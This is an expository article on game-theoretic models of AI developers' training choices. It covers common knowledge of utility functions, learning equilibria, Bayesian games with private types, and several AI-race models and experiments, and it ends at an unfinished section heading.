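# Common knowledge of developers' utility functions in the game theory of AI training choices

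## The game between developers and what common knowledge means

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what the others choose. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in such a situation when they decide what kind of system to build. A developer whose AI exploits every advantage may profit if a rival's AI holds back, but both developers may end up worse off if neither AI holds back.

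In models of this decision, the developer is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf an AI acts, and the AI system is its *agent*. The developer's move, called a *training choice*, is to decide which agent to train and deploy, including its goals, the rules it follows and how it forms beliefs. Analysts usually assume that every developer's utility function is common knowledge. A utility function describes a developer's aims by assigning numbers to outcomes to show which ones the developer prefers and by how much. Common knowledge is demanding because it requires that everyone knows these aims, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Researchers disagree about whether a model of AI development should start with this assumption.

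### The learning game

A compact statement of the game comes from Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a post about how AI systems from different developers might avoid catastrophic conflict. In it, n principals deploy their agents at the same moment, and the agents act for them for the rest of time. Principal i's agent is a learning algorithm σᵢ, a rule that turns the history of the agent's observations into its next action. Let σ stand for the whole list of algorithms (σ₁, …, σₙ), and Vᵢ(σ) for the long-run payoff that principal i can expect when those algorithms interact. Clifton calls this the learning game. The list σ is a *learning equilibrium* if, for every principal i and every alternative algorithm σ′ᵢ,

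Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the algorithms of everyone except i. No principal, in other words, gains by deploying something else while the others keep what they have. This is the standard idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, applied to the choice of algorithms. Clifton's interest in it is practical. An agreement among developers that forms an equilibrium enforces itself, since each has reason to keep to it as long as it expects the others to.

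The requirement that the algorithms themselves be in equilibrium goes back to Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (2002). It is stricter than requiring the algorithms to reach an equilibrium of the underlying game. Many learning algorithms do that when they play against copies of themselves, but a player might have done better with a different algorithm that exploited the copies. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) draws this distinction and adds that for some classes of games there may be no algorithm that meets the stricter requirement. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015), which also uses the name "learning game", asks whether there is a way of learning that leads to equilibrium in every finite game and that each player would want to adopt if all the others did.

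*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose software sets prices. Each algorithm gradually moves towards whichever price currently raises its own firm's profit, and the firm chooses only how fast it moves. In the paper's numerical example, each firm earns 8 if both charge a high price and loses 1 if both charge a low one; if only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. The low price is better whatever the rival does, so both firms end up charging it at any pair of speeds, but the speeds affect their profits along the way. The fastest algorithm is not always best, because when firm 1's algorithm cuts its price sooner, firm 2 has more to gain from cutting too, so firm 2's algorithm lowers its price faster and the profitable period ends earlier for both. If both algorithms start out charging the high price 90%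 of the time and firm 2's speed is 1, firm 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91.

Firm 1 could not find that figure from its own accounts. It needs firm 2's profits both to work out how firm 2's algorithm will move and to predict which speed firm 2 will choose. The same holds for the general learning game, where the definition of equilibrium includes a payoff function for every principal but doesn't specify who knows those functions. In a note, Clifton sets aside the problem of truthfully eliciting them and expects deployed agents to have private information about their payoffs in practice.

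### Aims, agents' goals and beliefs about risk

The game can be affected by what a developer wants, what its agent pursues, and how likely the developer thinks various dangers are. These are easy to confuse. Clifton deliberately merges the first two by assuming that an agent's objective perfectly captures what its principal values. This keeps alignment failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong thing, out of an analysis of coordination failures.

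*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses separate payoff tables for the agents and the principals, both of which depend on what the agents do. In one example, a self-driving car takes the motorway, which scores higher on the car's objective, although its passenger would have preferred the scenic road along the beach.

A gap of this kind can be deliberate. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan study users who each tell a learning agent what they want, truthfully or not, before it plays a game on their behalf. They call a game manipulation-free if truthful declarations by all users form a Nash equilibrium, and they find classes of games that are not. In those games, a user can do better by giving the agent a goal that differs from the user's own. Someone who knew the agent's goal exactly would then have the wrong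 idea of what the user wants.

A developer's expected payoff from a training choice depends on its beliefs about risk as well as its utilities, because it rarely knows what the choice will lead to. To calculate the payoff, the developer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds the results. Suppose that a developer that alone deploys an aggressive agent wins a lead worth 6 to it, unless the lead provokes a government crackdown, which leaves it with 0. If the developer puts the chance of a crackdown at one half, its expected payoff is 3. A second developer with the same utilities that puts the chance at one sixth expects 5. A rival that knew these utilities exactly, but not the developers' beliefs, could not tell the two apart and would not know which payoff to write in its table. If the rival knew only that a developer's expected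 payoff was 5, it could not tell whether that developer strongly wanted to lead or thought a crackdown unlikely.

The numbers have no fixed scale either. Sourbut and colleagues note that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, meaning that one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. The relative sizes of the gaps between a single developer's numbers are therefore meaningful, but it means nothing by itself that one developer assigns an outcome 5 and another assigns it 3.

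### From mutual knowledge to complete information

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which each student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. The lateness is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that nobody else is aware of it. It becomes common knowledge when one student says aloud that the instructor told him he would be late again.

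Announcing something everybody already knows can change what people do. Suppose that exactly two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each diner sees every face except their own, so everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have reached this conclusion, because neither would have known that the other knew at least one diner was messy.

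Philosophers and economists have defined common knowledge in several ways. The direct definition uses a hierarchy. A fact is first-order mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, second-order mutual knowledge if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge if this holds at every order. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis looked for a finite set of conditions that would generate the hierarchy. Roughly, he held that a fact is common knowledge if some public state of affairs, such as an announcement in a room, gives everyone reason to believe the fact and to believe that all the others have noticed that state of affairs. The people must also share standards of reasoning, so that each can work out what the others will infer. Lewis later regretted the term because his account doesn't guarantee that what people commonly "know" is true.

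Robert Aumann's 1976 formulation of common knowledge starts from possible states of the world. Each person's information divides these states into cells, which are groups of states that the person cannot tell apart. A chain starts at the actual state, and each step moves to a state that somebody cannot distinguish from the previous one. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every state that such a chain can reach. For example, every student may know that the instructor is late, while one student thinks it possible that another thinks the instructor may be on time. A chain then reaches a state where the instructor is on time, so the lateness is not common knowledge.

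*Complete information* is the modelling assumption that the players, their options and their utility functions are all common knowledge. It lets each principal fill in everyone's payoffs and rely on the others to use the same table. It does not specify what the others will choose, and rational choice is a separate assumption that models add. If the payoffs are expected payoffs, as in the learning game, complete information must also cover the beliefs behind them, since common knowledge of utilities alone would not resolve the crackdown example.

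Developers may not be able to replace the assumption of common knowledge by having their agents learn the relevant facts from dealing with each other. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models two players who choose learning algorithms for a long series of rounds. One player knows which game they are in, including both players' utilities, while the other has only an imperfect signal. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could secure by committing to a strategy and letting the other respond to it. The informed player always has an equilibrium in which she gets this value. For some sets of possible games, the less informed player cannot get hers, averaged over those games, in any equilibrium in which neither player randomises over algorithms. Either the informed player's behaviour reveals too little, or it would reveal enough for the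 other player to profit, in which case the informed player would have picked an algorithm that revealed less. The result concerns particular games and an exacting benchmark, so it shows that interaction can fail to close the gap between two equally rational players, not that it generally fails. The model also still assumes common knowledge, though of the set of possible games and the accuracy of each player's signal rather than of the utilities themselves.

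### Restrained and aggressive agents

A toy example with two developers shows what the assumption does. Each trains either a *restrained* or an *aggressive* agent. A real training choice would determine how an agent behaves in countless situations, but reducing it to two labels is a familiar simplification. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) describes models of this sort as "meta games" over styles of play, such as passive and aggressive poker. Each developer is either *cautious* or *competitive*, and its payoffs are as follows.

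| Its own agent | The other's agent | Payoff if cautious | Payoff if competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Restrained | 4 | 4 |
| Aggressive | Restrained | 3 | 5 |
| Restrained | Aggressive | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 2 | 2 |

The two kinds of developer differ only in their payoff from being aggressive against a restrained rival. In the example, this difference is assumed to come from different aims, although in the crackdown case different beliefs produced the same payoffs of 3 and 5.

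A competitive developer gets 5 from aggression and 4 from restraint if its rival is restrained, and 2 from aggression and 0 from restraint if its rival is aggressive. Aggression is better either way, so the developer doesn't need to know anything about its rival to choose it. Two competitive developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the pricing game of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues. Both train aggressive agents and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had chosen restraint.

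A cautious developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival shows restraint, it prefers restraint (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if the rival is aggressive, it prefers aggression (2 rather than 0). A cautious developer that knows its rival is competitive can infer that the rival will be aggressive, so it will choose aggression too. Under complete information, mutual aggression is therefore the only equilibrium for any pair that includes a competitive developer.

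Two cautious developers have two equilibria in which neither randomises: both restrained, worth 4 to each, and both aggressive, worth 2 to each. Which of them comes about depends on what each developer expects. If p is the probability that a cautious developer assigns to its rival's being restrained, restraint gives it an expected payoff of 4p and aggression gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good only if

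4p ≥ p + 2, that is, p ≥ 2/3.

So a cautious developer will still train an aggressive agent if it is only 60% confident that its rival will be restrained, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. At exactly 2/3 confidence it is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium where each developer is restrained with probability 2/3.

The threshold depends on how much the developer loses by making the wrong choice. If it holds back against an aggressive rival, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. If it is aggressive against a restrained rival, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. The threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. Rescaling the utility function multiplies both losses by the same factor and leaves the threshold unchanged, but a change in aims moves it. If the payoff from aggression against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 3.5, the developer must be 80%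 confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At 4 it needs certainty, and above 4 it becomes competitive. In the crackdown story, where a lead is worth 6, the payoff is 4 when the developer puts the chance of a crackdown at one third.

A developer's aims can even reverse the effect of its confidence that a rival will hold back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both yield, 4 for standing firm against a player who yields, 2 for yielding to a player who stands firm, and 0 if both stand firm. The threshold is again 2/3, but now a player yields only if the chance that the other yields is *at most* 2/3. Evidence of a rival's restraint would lead a cautious developer to show restraint too, but it would push a developer with Chicken payoffs towards aggression. Predicting the effect of a reassuring message therefore requires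 knowing which kind of developer is receiving it.

Mutual knowledge of aims is not enough to keep two cautious developers from training aggressive agents. Suppose each knows that the other is cautious but believes that the other mistakes it for a competitive one. Each then expects the other to prepare for aggression and trains an aggressive agent in response, so both get a payoff of 2. Common knowledge of the aims rules out this misunderstanding, but mutual aggression remains an equilibrium because each developer's confidence in its rival's restraint depends on how confident the rival is that the developer will show restraint, and so on through higher levels of belief.

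If a developer is unsure whether its rival is cautious or competitive, the situation is a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to one another's aims. Whether players need common knowledge to reach an equilibrium is a separate question. Even when all players are sure of one another's aims, they can have difficulty choosing between equilibria, which Clifton calls the equilibrium selection problem. Two teams might each train an AI system to play its part in a reasonable equilibrium, but the systems can still do badly against each other if those parts belong to different equilibria. In the toy example, this mismatch leaves the restrained side with 0 and the aggressive side with 3. Clifton suggests that the teams talk before they deploy their systems and agree on one equilibrium.

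## The case for assuming that developers know each other's aims

If two developers both train aggressive agents, an outside observer cannot tell why from that alone. Both developers may be competitive, or both may be cautious but have misread each other, or have known each other's aims and still expected aggression. Better information would help developers who misread each other, but not two competitive ones, who would need a penalty or some other change in their payoffs.

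The main argument for assuming that developers' aims are common knowledge is that it lets an analyst study coordination problems separately from information problems. Under this assumption, developers cannot misread each other's aims, so any failure in the model must come from the payoffs or from what the developers expect each other to do. Telling them more about each other's aims would not prevent such a failure.

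Clifton's learning game assumes that developers' utility functions are common knowledge. It leaves out misaligned agents and untruthful reports of utilities, so neither can cause a failure in the model. Clifton treats agents' private information separately, as a "prior selection problem" about the beliefs they start with.

The assumption also gives each pair of developers a short, fixed list of equilibria. Without it, an analyst can explain either choice in the example of restrained and aggressive agents by adjusting what a cautious developer believes about its rival's aims. When the aims are known, someone who disagrees with the prediction can point to the payoff they think is wrong.

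### Choosing between equilibria

Clifton uses an unequal version of Chicken to show what can still go wrong. If player 1 alone stands firm, it gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 alone stands firm, it gets 2 and player 1 gets −1.5. Both do badly if neither yields. The two play infinitely many rounds and care about their average payoffs.

By results known as folk theorems, some Nash equilibrium of such a repeated game produces any pair of long-run average payoffs that the players could reach by some sequence of moves, provided each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee alone. In such an equilibrium, both players follow the same sequence and answer any departure with a long run of punishments, which makes departing unprofitable. In Clifton's game, player 1 can guarantee −1.5 and player 2 can guarantee −1 by always yielding. A great many sequences give both players at least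 these amounts, so the game has many equilibria.

Several plans look fair. The players might take turns standing firm, which gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. They might aim for equal payoffs, in which case player 2 stands firm 12 times for every 7 times that player 1 does, and each averages about 0.9. Player 2 might reject both plans and demand more, arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Knowing the utility functions does not settle the argument, or even what "equal payoffs" means, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. Doubling all of player 2's numbers would change the ratio that equalises the payoffs from 12:7 to 14:11.

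Two agents can end up in conflict when they follow different equilibria. Suppose player 1's agent takes turns, yielding in the first round and standing firm in the second, while player 2's agent follows the equal-payoff plan and stands firm for the first twelve rounds. Their actions are compatible in the first round, but in the second both stand firm. Each then sees the other as having departed from the plan and punishes it, so both keep standing firm round after round. Either agent would have done well against a partner trained on the same plan, so Clifton argues that developers cannot establish that an agent is safe by evaluating it in isolation from the agents it will meet.

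The principals also need to agree on more than a welfare function, which is a formula, such as the sum of the payoffs, that scores outcomes for the group as a whole. Different sets of agents can earn the same score. For example, the long-run average payoffs are the same whether player 1 stands firm in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds, or the reverse. A welfare function that depends only on those averages ranks the two arrangements equally, but two agents that each expect to go first will clash in the first round.

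A developer's aims exist before the game begins, but its choice of agent depends partly on which agent it expects its rival to deploy. A developer that knew exactly which agent its rival would deploy could train a good response to it, but because each choice depends on the other, the two have to settle them jointly. Clifton suggests that the principals could build a single agent together, or coordinate on a full set of learning algorithms that maximise an agreed welfare function and punish departures from it. If that is too much to agree on, they could at least fix the bargaining procedure that their agents will use when the stakes are highest.

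### A race between two countries

In other models the main question is whether restraint can be an equilibrium at all. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce that question to one inequality. In their model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country acts as a principal directing its own companies, though it chooses a pace of development rather than a particular agent. It can follow a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries choose simultaneously, with the same information and the same view of the benefits and dangers.

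The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' utility by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Consider a country whose rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, it raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and it has to bear the cost c. So it does better to accelerate if

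(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, the country bears c whatever it does, but accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5. It therefore does better to accelerate too, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium at every value of c.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The left-hand side of the inequality is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Its own strategy | The other's strategy | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
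|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 8 − c | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 4 − c | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 6 − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 at the baseline. When c is 3, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The gains and losses from switching strategy are the same as those of the competitive and cautious developers in the earlier example. A country that faces a cost of 3 must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. In general, the confidence it needs is (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c. Doubling the cost to 6 would lower the requirement to one third, but no finite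 cost would lower it to zero.

All this depends on the countries sharing one estimate of c. Suppose instead that country 1 believes the cost is 1, country 2 believes it is 3, and each knows what the other believes. Country 1 expects to gain from accelerating, whatever country 2 does, so it accelerates. Country 2 would prefer that both hold back, but it foresees country 1's choice. By its own estimate, it then gets 3 if it accelerates and 1 if it holds back, so it accelerates too. The outcome is the same as if both put the cost at 1.

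As in the crackdown example, the two countries may have identical aims and disagree only about how likely the danger is. They would then still race even if their utility functions were common knowledge, but persuading country 1 that the cost was really 3 would make mutual restraint an equilibrium. If country 2 wrongly assumed that country 1 already shared its estimate, it might hold back and get 1, its worst payoff.

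Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and incomplete information among the complications that future work could add. They also advise that the United States and China would need ways to establish common knowledge by sharing information, and to verify each other's commitments, before they could cooperate. The model thus assumes a shared assessment that, on this advice, governments would first have to build. The inequality can still be correct, but it applies only to what the countries would do once they shared that assessment.

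In a second version of the model, the countries continue round after round until AGI arrives. Let p be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round, C the interim return to each country when both keep to the baseline, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes one strategy at the start, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

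With the numbers above, a cost of 1 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the left-hand side is one ninth, so the payoff from restraint would need to be only about 0.11 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone to remove the Prisoner's Dilemma. Countries that can respond to each other can also use a "grim trigger", in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing, which is different from knowing what it wants.

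### When racing and pacing are both equilibria

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written in September 2026 after several heads of AI companies had spoken in favour of slowing down, models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate that never falls as the distance from the threshold grows. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β.

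The paper compares two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance with it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the model's actual risk. The results below concern equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold.

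| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth the risk even though both firms do it. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because its restraint no longer slows the rival. It loses growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds that figure. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range of hazards in which the firms' known aims do not determine whether they race or pace.

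One of the paper's examples falls inside this range. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. At the example's discount rate of 3, a leading firm that paces until a constantly racing rival catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. Two level firms that both paced would each earn 0.4. Each firm would therefore earn about 16% more if both paced, but a leader that slowed down alone would earn about 1.5% less.

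Fudenberg and Koh write the profit function, discount rate, safety speed and hazard into the game as givens and allow no private types. This has much the same effect as assuming that the firms have common knowledge of these payoffs, though they do not state that assumption. They describe only the firms' initial history as commonly known, in a later version of the model where capabilities are partly hidden.

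In that version, a new model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race undetected during the lag and build a lead that it keeps even if the rival then races too. Mutual racing is now an equilibrium at every level of risk. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. When the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard itself always stays below the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, the paper's formula gives a longest workable lag of about 0.61 time units.

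Since the firms' aims are the same in both versions, the hidden work alone accounts for the difference. That effect would be harder to isolate if firms in the model were also unsure of each other's aims. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

### Other assumptions about danger

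Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had reached a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In its model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms stop. A firm that stops can't start again, its rival sees immediately when it stops, and it is common knowledge that both firms are rational. If the risk is high enough, there is a point beyond which a firm would not want to continue even if its rival stayed where it was. In equilibrium, the technology never advances past that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

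The result weakens when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one of the paper's numerical examples, racing forever becomes an equilibrium again if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. The result weakens further if a firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. With an average delay of 2 units in the same example, the paper's formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational firms become rapidly less likely to race forever as the probability each assigns to the other being rational rises. But a rival that never stops might be rational and have aims that make racing worthwhile. The other firm would see the same conduct, so this part of the paper in effect drops the assumption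 that aims are common knowledge.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced but none if it paused. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the parameter for technological uncertainty is 0.2. By the paper's formulas, mutual racing is then the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times the value of a safe win. Between about 0.76 and 2.2 times that value, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and above that range only mutual pausing is. When one state is ahead, there can also be a stable outcome in which the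 leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In the RAND model, by contrast, no cost is high enough to rule out mutual acceleration. The models differ in what happens to a country that holds back alone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it bears the full cost as soon as its rival accelerates, so its restraint protects nobody. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it still has some chance of winning the race and preventing a catastrophe, which can make pausing worthwhile even against a rival that races. Because both models assume known payoffs, a reader can trace their different results to this one point and ask which account of the danger is more plausible.

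A race that can occur under full information may be less bad when the players know less, though, so full information is not necessarily the most favourable case. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the size of a rival's lead would make a moratorium stable in more circumstances. They cite earlier work in which players who know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety. They also treat how bad a catastrophe would be as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

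### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can come closer to the assumption than any real industry, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and both players compete under the same rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk of this grew with that player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

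The experimenters had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each player's attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, the clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical model, the odds were about 1.8 times as high, with the other predictors at their reference values.

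The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had both just chosen safely, being further ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048) in the fullest model, and was not significant (p = 0.113) without players' first-round choices in the model.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, the model favours constant unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60% it favours starting unsafely and then responding to the opponent, and at 90% it favours starting safely and then responding. But in the version that best fits the participants' behaviour, payoffs have very little influence and there is much more random variation. This version reproduces the broad differences between the groups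 but gives little reason to think that people worked out the best response to the payoffs and played it.

An experiment like this can show whether people behave as the posted payoffs predict, but not whether they would behave as predicted if their utility functions were common knowledge, because the posted payoffs need not be their utilities. A player who hates losing values a win at more than its posted payoff, and a player who resents being overtaken may enjoy retaliating. Either feeling could make a player respond to an opponent's last move, but a player with neither feeling could respond the same way by following the kind of punishment strategy on which the folk theorems rely. The measure of risk attitudes can't distinguish these explanations, because it covers attitudes to gambles and not to rivals. To do so, an experimenter would have to measure how much each player minds being beaten,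 and then tell both players the results.

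## The case for modelling uncertainty about aims

Outside the laboratory, developers do not have measurements of how much their rivals mind losing, so each has to guess what the others want. Wrong guesses can lead two developers into a race that neither wanted. Some researchers conclude that assuming developers know each other's aims leaves out a main cause of conflict, and that models should include this uncertainty.

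### Types and a common prior

The standard way to model uncertainty about other players' aims comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. He thought that game theorists had made little progress with games involving this uncertainty because of an infinite regress. What developer 1 does depends on what it believes about developer 2's payoffs, on what it believes developer 2 believes about developer 1's payoffs, and so on. An analyst who tried to write all this down would need a probability distribution over payoffs, then a distribution over such distributions, without end.

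Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out. He imagines that chance draws these before the firms set their prices. Each firm sees only the draws that concern itself, but both know the probability of every combination. They are then like card players who know what is in the deck but not what is in each other's hands, and game theorists already had methods for such games.

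The method starts by giving each developer a *type*, which is its private information and may include its beliefs as well as its utility function. The two developers in the crackdown example have the same utilities but different types, because they disagree about the danger. Harsanyi also notes that players may know how a rival ranks the outcomes without knowing how much risk it would take to get a better one. They could not work out from the ranking alone how confident a cautious developer has to be before it holds back.

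The *common prior*, P, is a probability distribution over every combination of types, and all the developers know it. Once a developer learns its own type, it uses P to work out how likely each type of rival is. A *strategy* is a rule that gives a training choice for every type the developer might have. The developer uses only the part of the rule for its actual type, but its rivals have to consider the whole rule because they don't know which type that is.

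Write τᵢ for developer i's type, sᵢ(τᵢ) for the training choice it makes if it has that type, and τ₋ᵢ and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's types and strategies. The strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every developer i, every type τᵢ and every alternative choice a,

Σ P(τ₋ᵢ | τᵢ) Vᵢ(sᵢ(τᵢ), s₋ᵢ(τ₋ᵢ); τᵢ) ≥ Σ P(τ₋ᵢ | τᵢ) Vᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(τ₋ᵢ); τᵢ),

where both sums run over all the types that the others might have. The left-hand side is the payoff that developer i expects from following its strategy, averaged over the rivals it might be facing. The right-hand side is what it expects from switching to a. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that an analyst could treat each type as a separate player. The condition is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium among all these players.

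The probabilities are conditional on a developer's own type because types may be correlated. Suppose both developers are cautious with probability 0.5, both are competitive with probability 0.3, and each of the two mixed pairs has probability 0.1. An outsider would give each developer a 40% chance of being competitive. But a cautious developer can treat its own caution as evidence about its rival, so it puts the chance that the rival is competitive at 0.1/0.6, or one sixth.

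### Two cautious developers who race

In the example of restrained and aggressive agents, suppose that each developer is competitive with probability q, independently of the other. A competitive developer trains an aggressive agent whatever it believes. A cautious one that expects other cautious developers to hold back will meet restraint with probability 1 − q. Restraint then gives it 4(1 − q), and aggression gives it 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q. It does at least as well by holding back if

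4(1 − q) ≥ 3 − q, that is, q ≤ 1/3.

This follows from the earlier requirement of two-thirds confidence, but now the rival's possible aims limit how confident a developer can be. If q is 0.4, a cautious developer can be at most 60% sure that its rival will hold back, even if it is certain that every cautious developer would. That is less than two-thirds, so every developer trains an aggressive agent. In 36% of pairs, both developers are cautious, and each gets 2 although both would have preferred the 4 from mutual restraint. Neither has made a mistake, since 0.4 was the correct figure.

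The table compares a developer's average payoff when developers know each other's aims with its average payoff when they know only q. Cautious developers are assumed to hold back whenever that is an equilibrium.

| q | Type of developer | Payoff if aims are known | Payoff if aims are private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cautious | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | Competitive | 2 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | Cautious | 3.2 | 2 |
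| 0.4 | Competitive | 2 | 2 |

When q is 0.2, cautious developers hold back, and they get nothing if their rival turns out to be competitive. Competitive developers gain from secrecy because cautious rivals hold back, which they would not do against a developer they knew to be competitive. When q is 0.4, secrecy lowers cautious developers' average payoff by 1.2 and benefits nobody.

Universal aggression is an equilibrium at any q, even a low one, because a cautious developer that expects aggression from every type does best to match it. An observer who sees two aggressive agents therefore can't infer q. The complaint that an analyst can explain any outcome by adjusting what developers believe still has some force, although the analyst now has to state the belief as a number that others can dispute.

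### Why developers cannot simply say what they want

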